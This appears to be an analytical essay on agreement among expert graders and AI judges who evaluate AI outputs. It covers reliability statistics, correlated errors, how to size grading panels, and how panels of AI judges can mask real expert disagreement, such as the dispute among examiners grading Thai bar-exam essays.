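In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, two specialists in skin and sexually transmitted diseases graded 180 AI answers on six scales and never differed by more than a point. Agreement was much lower in *Clinical Validation of Medical-based Large Language Model Chatbots on Ophthalmic Patient Queries* (2026), where graders assessed answers about eye problems. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether answers from five AI models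 were correct. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested chatbots in conversations about adolescent mental health. Three clinicians from a pool of ten graded each conversation, deciding whether a criterion applied and, if so, whether the chatbot had met, partly met or missed it.

| Study | What the experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Toward safer digital sexual health communication* | Six qualities of answers about sexually transmitted infections | ICC 0.79 to 0.95 |
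| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | Safety of conversations about suicide risk | Alpha 0.77 |
| *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | Correctness of clinical answers | Kappa 0.61 on average |
| *SAFE-Teen* | Whether safety criteria applied and were met | Alpha 0.55 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether medical criteria were met | Kappa about 0.36, calculated from their figures |
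| *Clinical Validation of Medical-based Large Language Model Chatbots on Ophthalmic Patient Queries* | Five qualities of answers about eye problems | ICC 0.11 to 0.53 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Eight qualities of mental health replies | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |

The medical field doesn't explain the order in the table well. Psychiatry has no blood test for a good reply, as B put it, but ophthalmology has physical measurements, and on some qualities its graders didn't agree much better than the psychiatrists. The second-highest agreement in the table is for suicide risk, one of the subjects that most divided Jafari's psychiatrists.

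That study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, is the most useful comparison. Three of six clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and all three agreed on 74.7% of the ratings. Their form had 30 items, mostly about specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one direct question about safety. On each dimension, the most serious fault a clinician marked determined the conversation's rating, so clinicians didn't have to decide how much a good feature made up for a bad one.

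The form also had a rule for the issue that divided A and C. Graders had to rate a chatbot that never mentions being an AI as "suboptimal" but with low potential for harm. A clinician who shared A's view would have had to apply that rule too. High agreement here therefore shows that clinicians can follow a detailed rule, but not that they would have chosen the same one.

Other features of the study made agreement easier. All six clinicians worked for the company that ran the study, and after each batch of 30 conversations the researchers calculated agreement and gave feedback. The conversations also varied much more than the psychiatrists' replies. Some simulated users had no suicide risk and others were in immediate danger, and the clinicians put 30.7% of ratings in the best category and 23.9% in the most harmful one. Such variety can greatly increase reliability even when graders disagree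 just as much. If graders' disagreements have a variance of 0.5 and the quality of the conversations has a variance of 1.5, reliability is 0.75. If the variance in quality is only 0.2, the same graders' reliability is 0.29.

In *SAFE-Teen*, clinicians reached an alpha of only 0.55 despite detailed criteria and two calibration sessions. The paper attributes this to real differences in clinical judgment about when a criterion applies. A criterion such as "refers the user to a crisis line" is clear enough once everyone agrees that there is a crisis, but deciding whether an ambiguous message from a teenager amounts to one takes the kind of judgment the criterion was supposed to replace. The explanation is plausible, but like the claims about the psychiatrists, it is weakened by the lack of repeated grades.

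Graders can also disagree often when they are given defined categories. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), a professional annotation team and a non-expert judged whether later astronomy papers had answered 90 research questions, some of them AI-generated. They had four defined categories and worked examples, but agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.17). Mao blames the categories, although the non-expert's lack of training could be part of the reason.

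How much the psychiatrists disagreed also depended on which chatbot they were grading. On boundaries, their grades were on average 0.92 points from the group's mean for GPT-5's replies and 0.65 points for Llama 3.2's. A developer who measures how well experts agree on one model's answers can't assume they will agree as well on another's.

### Would the same experts give the same grades again?

Neither main study can show how much of its disagreement is chance. If the HealthBench physicians shared one standard but each independently made errors on 13% of cases, they would disagree on about 22.5% of cases, which matches the observed rate. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that they can't rule out a large role for chance. They cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice and, for a borderline kind of abnormality, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.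 Based on this, they suggest that inconsistency within each physician could account for 20% to 40% of the residual. Since only about three quarters of the residual is disagreement, that would be roughly a quarter to a half of the disagreement. This estimate is a guess, because judging a biopsy isn't much like judging a chatbot's answer.

There is little direct evidence from people who grade the same AI output twice. The experts who scored business proposals for Lin and colleagues changed most of the scores they revisited after three months, though never by more than a point. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one scorer, a community representative rather than a professional expert, rated some images again after six months. The two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54, and most changes were by one step. Several ratings fell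 because the scorer noticed something they had missed, such as a guide dog without the right equipment or a cane in a situation where nobody would use one, so those first ratings were errors by the scorer's own later judgment. A kappa of 0.54 between one person's two attempts is lower than the agreement between different people in four of the studies in the table, so a grader's first rating may not reflect a settled standard.

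Replacing the whole panel is a harsher test. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second panel of experts scored 30 hospital cases that a first panel had already scored. The rank correlation between the panels was 0.40 for the diagnosis, 0.31 for the reasoning, 0.29 for safety and 0.11 for the list of alternative diagnoses. Overall strictness doesn't affect rank correlations, so the panels ordered the AI systems' answers differently. The exact values are uncertain with so few cases, and the second panel may have had different standards, made different mistakes or both. The researchers would have needed the first panel to score the 30 cases again to find out how much of the difference was chance.

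## Does adding graders help?

When experts disagree about a piece of work, the usual remedy is to consult more experts. Whether this helps depends on what the grades should estimate, which we call the target quantity. Suppose a developer asks cardiologists to pass or fail an AI-written report on a heart drug. The developer might want to know at least three things.

| Target quantity | Question about the report | What extra graders do |
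|---|---|---|
| Quality under one stated standard | Does it meet our written criteria? | Cancel out independent mistakes, but not shared ones |
| The average or majority verdict of a profession | Would most cardiologists pass it? | Make the estimate as precise as the budget allows, if the graders are typical of the profession |
| The spread of verdicts | How divided would cardiologists be? | Reveal a division that a few graders can easily miss |

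Whether a verdict is wrong depends on what the developer wants to know. Suppose the written criteria tolerate rounding errors, but one cardiologist fails the report for containing one. That verdict is a mistake if the developer wants to know whether the report meets the criteria, but not if they want to know what cardiologists think, because it accurately records one cardiologist's opinion.

### Graders who make the same mistakes

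Averaging works best when graders make different mistakes. To see how much shared mistakes matter, suppose that every grader's errors have the same variance and that the errors of any two graders have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the sum of *n* grades consists of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, and each covariance is *r* times the variance. Dividing the total by *n*² gives the error variance of the mean:

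error variance of the mean = error variance of one grader × (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

If *r* is 0, ten graders reduce the error variance to a tenth. If *r* is 0.3, ten graders reduce it only to 37% of the original, and a million graders would still leave 30%. We can also express this as the effective number of graders, which is how many independent graders would give an equally precise mean:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

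However large the panel, this number stays below 1 ÷ *r*.

| Error correlation | 3 graders | 10 graders | 50 graders | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

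Judging by the table, a developer should often look for graders who make different mistakes before looking for more graders. Averaging three graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 reduces error almost as much as averaging ten whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. If everyone on the panel is a cardiologist who never checks citations, adding one librarian may help more than adding five more cardiologists. But if the developer wants to measure quality under one standard, the new graders should still apply that standard, because a grader who applies a different one adds a new error.

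It's hard to measure *r* without an answer key, because two graders who agree may both be right or may share a mistake. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates the effective number for human annotators on three sets of short reasoning problems at 4.0 to 5.8, compared with little more than 2 for a panel of nine AI judges. Kohli counts an answer as an error if it differs from the majority of 100 annotators, so a mistake that most of them make doesn't count. The formula also leaves out any bias that all graders share, which averaging can't remove.

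The ceiling disappears if the target is the average verdict of a profession. A grader's error is then their distance from the profession's average for that report, and the errors of graders picked at random are uncorrelated, even if the profession has several schools of thought. But developers usually recruit through a few institutions, which makes the errors correlated again. Suppose 30 psychiatrists come from three clinics, ten from each, and the errors of colleagues at the same clinic have a correlation of 0.2. With ten as the group size, the formula gives 30 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2), so the 30 are equivalent to about 11 psychiatrists picked at random.

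### Two schools of experts

Suppose 60% of experts would pass a report and 40% would fail it, and each would give the same verdict next month. We pick a panel at random and take the majority verdict.

| Panel size | Probability that the panel passes the report | Probability that two such panels agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

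A panel of 101 graders almost always reaches the verdict that most experts hold, yet 40% of experts still reject the report. If that minority is right, for example because only they noticed that the report describes a made-up drug trial, adding graders makes the verdict less accurate. A single expert would be right 40% of the time, but the panel of 101 would be right only 2% of the time.

The same figures can also describe experts who share one standard. Suppose the report deserves a pass under that standard, and each expert independently recognises this 60% of the time. The panel again passes the report with probability 0.60, 0.65, 0.73, 0.85 and 0.98, but now a larger panel is more likely to reach the correct answer, not just the majority's. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, which says that if voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a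 majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

We can't tell by adding graders whether the experts belong to two schools with different standards or are all making independent mistakes, because both produce the same results at every panel size. Asking the same experts to grade again would help, since nobody would change their verdict if there were two schools, while 48% would if the mistakes were independent. A developer with money for 50 more grades might therefore learn more by asking 50 earlier graders to repeat their work than by recruiting 50 new ones.

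A stable majority also takes more graders when the vote is close. If 52% of the profession would pass the report, even a panel of 101 would pass it only about two thirds of the time. A more reliable answer may not be worth paying for, since about half the profession would disagree with either verdict.

Small panels are also misleading about how divided experts are. If experts split 60–40 on whether a report should pass, three graders will all agree 28% of the time. When we estimate the share of experts who would pass the report, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points with 25 graders and about 10 with 101.

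### How many psychiatrists would be enough?

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable a panel's average will be from the reliability of one grader, *R*:

reliability of the average of *n* graders = *n* × *R* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *R*)

The formula assumes that averaging leaves the differences between items unchanged and divides the variance from disagreement by *n*. It resembles the formula for the effective number of graders, so *R* and *r* are easy to confuse. A high *R* is good because it means that grades reflect differences between the items, whereas a high *r* means that graders tend to make the same errors.

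*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* gives the reliability of one psychiatrist's grades and of the average of all three psychiatrists' grades for each quality they graded. We can use the formula to estimate how many psychiatrists it would take to reach a reliability of 0.80.

| Quality graded | One psychiatrist | Average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
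| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 10 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 11 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 12 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 16 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 16 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 18 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 21 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |
| All grades pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 11 |

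The pooled figure of 11 graders is too low for most purposes, since six of the eight qualities need more. The two harm scales, which matter most for safety, need about 20. Pooling probably raises the reliability because the psychiatrists all gave higher grades for harm than for boundaries on average, and that agreement doesn't show which reply is better.

The psychiatrists differed mostly in strictness when grading boundaries, so ranking the replies on boundaries may take far fewer than 42 graders if the same people grade every reply. The figure of 42 applies if replies have to reach a fixed score, or if different people grade different replies.

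Jafari and colleagues say that "neither aggregation nor larger annotator pools can resolve" the psychiatrists' differences. They are right if the question is whose standard a chatbot should meet. The average opinion of 42 psychiatrists wouldn't show whether the AI reminders that psychiatrist C wanted help users. Someone would have to study what users do after they see a reminder.

But three psychiatrists are too few to show how common C's way of grading is in the profession, and the only way to find out is to add graders. C's average grade for boundaries was 2.13 and A's was 3.82. If half of all psychiatrists graded like C and half like A, the profession's average would be about 3.0. If only a tenth graded like C, it would be about 3.7. A developer might reasonably treat C's rule differently in the two cases.

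The figure of 42 is a weak extrapolation because it assumes that other psychiatrists differ from each other as much as these three did. Nearly all the variation in strictness on boundaries comes from C. The variance of the three psychiatrists' average grades is 0.82, but for A and B alone it is 0.04. If C's view is rare, 42 is far too high. Jafari and colleagues picked psychiatrists with different specialties, theoretical orientations and patients rather than choosing at random. This may have increased the disagreement, but all three trained in the United States, which may have reduced it.

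The study's confidence interval for boundaries, 0.051 to 0.123, implies a need for between 29 and 75 graders. That range is probably too narrow, because the interval seems to account for chance in which replies were sampled but not in which psychiatrists graded them. A better next step than recruiting 39 more people would be to ask about ten to grade a small selection of the replies, and then recalculate the range.

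### More items or more graders per item?

Physicians in HealthBench agreed with a kappa of about 0.36, which is close enough to an ICC here for a rough estimate with the Spearman-Brown formula. A reliability of 0.80 would take about eight physicians per case, or some 236,000 verdicts instead of the dataset's 60,896. But developers rarely need a reliable verdict on every reply. They more often want to know how good a system is on average, and for that, extra verdicts on the same reply may be a poor use of money.

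Suppose we have *N* items and *K* grades for each, and a different person gives every grade. The error variance of the overall average is:

item variance ÷ *N* + disagreement variance ÷ (*N* × *K*)

The budget fixes *N* × *K*, so the second term is the same however we divide the grades. The first term shrinks as we add items, so one grade per item is best. For example, if the item variance is 0.2 and the disagreement variance is 0.5, grading 600 replies once gives a standard error of 0.034. Grading 60 replies ten times gives 0.065, which is almost twice as large.

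This calculation assumes a different grader for every grade. If the same three people grade every reply and the variance of their strictness is 0.3, the standard error can't fall below 0.32, even with a million replies. Comparing two chatbots removes this problem if the same people grade both, because a strict grader is strict with each. But it doesn't remove preferences that favour one chatbot. If one chatbot often gives disclaimers and the other rarely does, C's rule affects the comparison on every reply, and more replies won't cancel it out.

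One grade per item also can't show how divided graders are. Two grades per item can show the average level of disagreement, but not how it is spread across items. Pairs of HealthBench physicians split on 22.5% of cases. That could happen if about 13% of physicians would dissent on each case, or if 45% of cases divided the profession evenly and the rest didn't divide it at all. The difference matters to a developer who wants to find controversial replies. Four physicians per case would start to distinguish the two situations, because two-against-two ties would occur on about 8% of cases in the first and 17% in the second.

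In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used simulations to study whether a budget is better spent on more ratings per item or on more items. The answer depended on how they scored the models. More ratings per item helped most when the score measured how far a model's answers were from people's ratings, while more items helped most when the score only counted how often one model was closer than the other. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings per item to detect a small difference in distance reliably, or 25,000 ratings in total, which is far more than most test sets contain.

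These simulations treated every rating as if it came from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, removed that assumption. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw items and human graders at random from a real dataset, to serve as the reference.
2. Create an ideal model, A, by drawing another set of human grades for the same items.
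3. Create a worse model, B, in the same way, but replace a share of its grades with random ones.
4. Test whether A is significantly closer to the reference than B is, and repeat this for different numbers of items and graders.

They ran the simulation once with new graders for each item and once with the same graders across items, which is the usual practice. One dataset, DICES, has 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people rated for safety. The other dataset in the table has 107,620 social media comments that people rated for toxicity in batches of 20. The table shows the smallest budget needed to detect the difference when 30% of B's grades were random, with the best number of graders per item in brackets.

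| Dataset | What the score compares | New graders for each item | Same graders across items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | The most common label | 5,000 grades (40) | 5,000 grades (40) |
| DICES | The full split of labels | 1,000 grades (40) | 1,000 grades (100) |
| Toxicity | The most common label | 500 grades (1) | 2,500 grades (1) |
| Toxicity | The full split of labels | 500 grades (9) | 1,000 grades (20) |

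Accounting for which grader gave each grade never made it easier to tell models apart and often made it much harder. A lenient grader who rates 50 conversations affects all 50 grades, so they contain less information than 50 grades from 50 people. An analysis that ignores this will find differences between models that another group of graders might not reproduce. The effect was larger when the models were more similar. When only 20% of model B's grades were random, comparing the most common labels on DICES took 25,000 grades with new graders for each item, but even 50,000 weren't enough when the same graders rated multiple items.

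*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) draws a simple rule from the group's work. Developers should add items to test whether a model matches the majority, and add graders to capture the range of opinion. Korn and Welty say about 1,000 grades can be enough if the developer divides them well between items and graders. The rule fits the toxicity data, but on DICES, 40 graders worked best even for testing whether a model matches the most common label. This may be because people are closely divided over many of the conversations, so it takes a large group to establish which label is most common.

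The exact numbers of graders are less certain than the direction of the effect. The toxicity dataset has only five graders per comment, so a simulated panel of 20 includes the same people several times. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five graders, the results resembled those for toxicity, which suggests that the best panel size depends partly on how many graders the dataset includes. They tested no panels larger than 100, so the best size for DICES could be even larger.

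The simulations also understate the risk of using few items. A budget of 1,000 grades with 100 graders per item covers only ten conversations. That was enough to detect B because B's faults were spread randomly over all the conversations. A real chatbot might do well in most conversations and give dangerous advice in one out of 50. A sample of ten conversations would miss the problem 82% of the time, no matter how many people graded them.

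Some other evidence favours labelling more items over collecting more labels per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how well a few labels predict the rest of a panel's labels, using three collections of dialogues in which people had labelled emotions. The second additional label for an item improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 comparisons, significantly in 14. So even a developer interested in the range of opinion may do better with a few labels on many items, if the aim is to predict opinion across the whole collection rather than measure it precisely for one item.

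### When each grade takes hours

These datasets contain short texts that people can rate quickly, and none comes from a panel of specialists. If an expert needs three hours to grade an AI-written research report, 1,000 grades would take 3,000 hours, or 75 weeks of full-time work. A more realistic 300 hours would produce 100 grades, and the best way to use them depends on the target quantity.

One grader per report is enough for most reports if the developer wants to know how well they meet one stated standard. The developer could have 60 reports graded once and another 20 graded twice, by different graders. The 20 pairs of grades would show roughly how often graders apply the standard differently. If they often do, the developer should clarify the standard before paying for more grades.

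An estimate of a profession's average verdict on the system depends more on the number of experts than on the number of grades per report. With the same variances as before, splitting 100 reports evenly among five experts gives a standard error of 0.26, while splitting them among 50 gives 0.11. The total grading time is the same, although recruiting and training 50 people costs more.

Estimating the spread of verdicts takes the most grading. Even if ten experts each grade the same ten reports, the estimated share of experts who would pass a given report has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points when opinion is split 60–40. That is enough to distinguish a report that almost everyone accepts from one that divides the profession, but not a 60–40 split from an even one. The ten reports may also not represent the system's other work.

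Developers can reduce grading time by having two people check the facts and citations and share the results, which leaves the other experts only the judgments on which they may reasonably differ. Suppose a full grade takes three hours, two for checking facts and one for reading and judging the report. Twenty full grades would take 60 hours, but two fact-checkers and 20 other experts would take only 24. But if both fact-checkers miss an invented drug trial, all 20 experts may miss it too, and their agreement will make the report look better than it is.

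## Do panels of AI judges reflect expert disagreement or hide it?

AI judges are the cheapest graders to add. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) paid $290.50 for about 267,000 verdicts, or roughly a tenth of a cent each. A developer who can't afford ten cardiologists could use ten models instead, but the models would represent the cardiologists' range of opinion only if they disagreed about the same reports and at least one of them took the minority's view.

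### Fifteen answers from a Thai bar examination

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 AI models grade the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar examination. The essays were five candidates' answers to three questions on company and partnership law. Every grader had the question, the Bar Council's grading regulation, the official answer and the candidate's answer. The examiners didn't practise together first, because the researchers wanted to see how they differed.

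Under the regulation, graders first check whether the conclusion matches the official answer, then judge the reasoning. For a correct conclusion, "unusable" reasoning earns 0 to 1 point, "acceptable" reasoning 5 to 6, and "good" reasoning 7 to 8. The regulation has no specific rule for an answer that reaches the right conclusion without citing the statute that decides the case. Three answers to one question did this, omitting Section 1023/1, which protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. In the answer that the study describes most fully, the candidate discussed good faith but cited only the general rule in Section 1023 and a provision on corporate purpose.

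| Disputed answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

On answer 1, A treated the missing citation as decisive, while B and C thought the candidate's analysis had covered the substance. A's general strictness explains little of the gap, because on the other 12 answers A averaged 5.50, not far below B's 6.25 and C's 6.08. On these three, A averaged 1.33, while B averaged 6.67 and C averaged 7.17.

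On the two questions where the regulation settled the grade, the examiners agreed with one another about as much as the three models in the table did. Krippendorff's alpha for the ten answers to those questions was 0.75 in both groups. On the five answers to the disputed question, alpha was −0.34 for the examiners and 0.68 for the models.

The full set of 26 models leaned the same way.

| Average grade on the three disputed answers | Models |
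|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1 |
| 4.50 to 4.83 | 3 |
| 5.17 to 5.83 | 4 |
| 6.00 to 7.83 | 16 |
| 8.17 to 8.50 | 2 |

Sixteen of the 26 models gave average grades between 6 and 8, the range of B's and C's grades. Akarajaradwong and colleagues count any model that averaged at least 5 as siding with B and C, which brings the number to 22. No model gave all three answers the low grades that A gave. A model's maker, size, price and legal skill made no visible difference. Eight of the models had also taken the exam, with totals between 8 and 20 out of 30, and seven of those eight sided with B and C as judges.

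On these three answers, GPT-5.4 Nano's grades were the closest to A's. It gave two of them 1 and 0.5, explaining that the omission ruined the reasoning, but it gave the third 5.5. A model can evidently apply the strict reading. But Nano would be a poor substitute for A, because their grades had a correlation of only 0.22 across all 15 answers.

The other models agree more in rejecting A's reading than in accepting B's and C's. On answer 1, all three models in the first table rated the reasoning "acceptable", a tier below "good". Like B and C, GPT-5.4 Mini gave the disputed answers high grades (7.5 to 8), but it used a different standard. It described the reasoning in its written explanations as wrong or incomplete and the conclusion as right, while B and C thought the reasoning was sound and gave high grades for that reason.

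This evidence comes from three answers to one question and a single dissenting examiner. A may be nearly alone among Thai examiners, or a third of them may grade the same way. No examiner graded the answers again, though A's low grades on all three make a slip unlikely. The study also describes agreement on the other 12 answers as universal, which is an overstatement, because the models' averages on those answers ranged at least from 4.71 to 7.41. The researchers tested only how each model reads the regulation by default and didn't tell any model to treat a missing citation as decisive, so we don't know whether the models would have followed that rule.

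### Choosing a judge by its agreement with the panel

Developers often choose an AI judge by how well it agrees with a panel of experts. Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that this filters out minority readings. Two of their three examiners share a reading, so the panel's average is closer to their grades, and a judge that grades like the third, Examiner A, looks inaccurate.

We can check this with the published grades by imagining models that copy each examiner perfectly on all 15 answers.

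| Candidate judge | Average distance from the panel's average | Correlation with the panel's average |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of A | 1.37 points | 0.89 |
| Perfect copy of B | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Perfect copy of C | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.97 | 0.65 |

If the developer chooses by distance, the argument holds: a perfect copy of a certified examiner ranks last, behind three models that don't copy anyone. The rule doesn't quite favour B and C either, because the panel's averages on the disputed answers are 5.33, 5.00 and 4.83. The best judge under this rule would give each of those answers about 5, a grade no examiner gave.

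If the developer chooses by correlation, the copy of A ranks first. A's grades vary the most, so they move the panel's average the most, and A's lower average doesn't affect the correlation. This advantage would shrink in a larger panel, where one dissenter has less influence on the average, and would disappear if the developer used the majority's grade as the reference. So whether the filter removes a minority reading depends on the measure, which developers may choose without thinking about minority readings.

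However, selection can't explain why A's reading was missing from the study, because nobody had picked the 26 models for their agreement with the examiners. A developer who wanted a strict judge and ignored the panel's average would still have found only Nano.

### Forty-five scientists and three models

The same contrast between settled and unsettled criteria appears in science. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. Two scientists independently assessed 908 of them, and three AI models then judged the same 908. The table gives agreement as Gwet's AC1.

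| Criterion | Two scientists | A scientist and a model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.82 | 0.77 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.91 |
| Evidence | 0.86 | 0.83 to 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Significance | 0.44 | 0.43 to 0.55 | 0.83 to 0.88 |

On correctness and evidence, all the pairs agreed well. On significance, two scientists gave different grades about 40% of the time, while two models did so only 11% to 15% of the time. Each model agreed with a scientist about as well as another scientist did, so a developer who compared one model with one expert would find nothing unusual. But a panel of several models would make a criticism's significance look nearly as easy to settle as its correctness, even though scientists often disagree about it.

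The researchers conclude that the models have settled on "a shared standard that does not fully match the human one", and say they can't tell which is closer to the truth. The scientists' comments on AI-written reviews suggest where such a standard might come from. Their most common complaint was that the AI reviewers didn't know the customs of the field. One AI reviewer criticized a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. A physicist replied that CERN keeps this information internally and doesn't expect authors to share it. Wanting reproducible results is a reasonable standard, just not this field's. If models apply the same general standard everywhere, they will agree with each other more than scientists do, since scientists' ideas of what matters depend on their training. (Those comments concern models that wrote reviews, so they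 are only indirect evidence about models that judge them.)

The AI-written reviews were also more alike than the human ones. The researchers compared each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. About 21% of these pairs made the same point when both reviewers were AIs, compared with 3% when both were human. Part of this gap arises because AI reviewers could list at most five criticisms, while human reviewers averaged about nine. If two reviewers share two criticisms, 2 of 16 pairs match when each lists four, but only 2 of 81 match when each lists nine. Length alone is unlikely to explain the whole sevenfold gap, but the gap would probably be smaller if the reviews were equally long.

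Even if models don't disagree with each other the way experts do, they might still be able to predict when experts will disagree. The researchers asked the three models to predict, for each of the 908 criticisms, which of ten outcomes the two scientists had produced, such as "both call it correct but they disagree about its significance". Claude Opus 4.7 was right 44.3% of the time, GPT-5.4 30.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 29.0%. Always predicting the outcome just quoted, which was the most common, would have been right 32.8% of the time, more often than two of the three models. That is a better baseline than the one the study uses, random guessing, which is too easy to beat at 10%.

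### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

The effective number of graders roughly measures how much a panel of AI judges adds. It falls as the graders' errors become more correlated. Kohli calculated it for nine models that judged whether one statement follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated it for models that chose the better of two chatbot answers. The judges in *SynthAVE* decided whether a product's description supports a claim about the product, such as what colour it is.

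| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 models from 7 developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 5 small models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Scarinci and colleagues: 7 models, each with 3 prompts | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In Kohli's main test of 1,000 pairs of statements, the majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Choosing models from different developers doesn't make the errors independent, since each of the three most similar pairs of judges combined models from two companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

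A larger effective number doesn't mean a better panel, since judges that guessed at random would be fully independent. The ten judges that Hossain and colleagues used were right only 63% of the time on average, compared with 92% for the three frontier models. Adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote improved only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that the three frontier models reached on their own.

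Ignoring the correlation can also make a comparison between two systems look more conclusive than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 answer pairs, each with ten votes. The difference between the systems was significant in 79% of the samples when the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when it treated each pair as one observation.

Correlated judges can still be useful, particularly if the standard is clear. Scarinci and colleagues asked whether a text supports a stated value, contradicts it or leaves it open, which usually has a checkable answer. Their majority vote beat every individual judge and matched the final labels 95% of the time. But that figure favors the majority vote, because they accepted the original label without human review whenever the majority agreed with it, which happened for 89% of products. Experts ruled on the other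 1,416 and sided with the majority on 786 (56%). A spot check of 400 accepted labels supports the method, since the expert overturned only 12, and none of the 100 on which all the judges had agreed.

### Shared mistakes or a shared standard?

All these calculations count a verdict as an error when it differs from the gold label, the answer the dataset records as correct. If that label is debatable, judges who share a reasonable standard will appear to be making the same mistake.

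Kohli's data allow a partial check, because 100 people labelled every pair of statements. All nine judges differed from the most common human label on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Of these, 36 came from the third of the pairs that most divided people, and on 22 of them no label had the support of half the people. On average, 35.3% of people had chosen the panel's answer, so on many of these pairs the judges sided with a large minority rather than simply blundering.

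In the Thai study, the models clustered near the majority's reading, but on these 51 pairs they clustered away from the most common one. So AI judges don't reliably follow either the majority or the minority of experts. They tend to gather around one answer, which makes the alternatives look less popular than they are. A split among AI judges is weak evidence of a split among people. In Kohli's test, the rank correlation between disagreement among the judges and disagreement among people was 0.30.

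A few bad labels can also make accurate judges look far more alike than they are. Suppose that 5% of the labels in a dataset of two-way choices are wrong, and that each judge independently makes a real mistake on 3% of the items. When a label is wrong, nearly all the judges disagree with it. Each judge then appears to be right about 92% of the time, and their "errors" have a correlation of about 0.59, although their real mistakes are unrelated. The three frontier models had almost the same figures, with 92% accuracy and a correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation, but they report this for the panel of five small models with two prompts each. Those models make many real mistakes, so a few bad labels matter less.

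They also tested the three frontier models on PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of preferences between chatbot answers. The models matched the reference label 71% of the time, and the correlation between their errors was 0.60. From these figures, we can estimate that any two models agreed about 84% of the time. The models therefore agreed with each other more often than with the reference labels, which either a shared standard or shared mistakes could explain.

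Some of the dependence seems to come from real mistakes, not just ambiguous items. Kohli found that the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed and the label is hard to dispute. That implies an error correlation of about 0.30 instead of 0.39.

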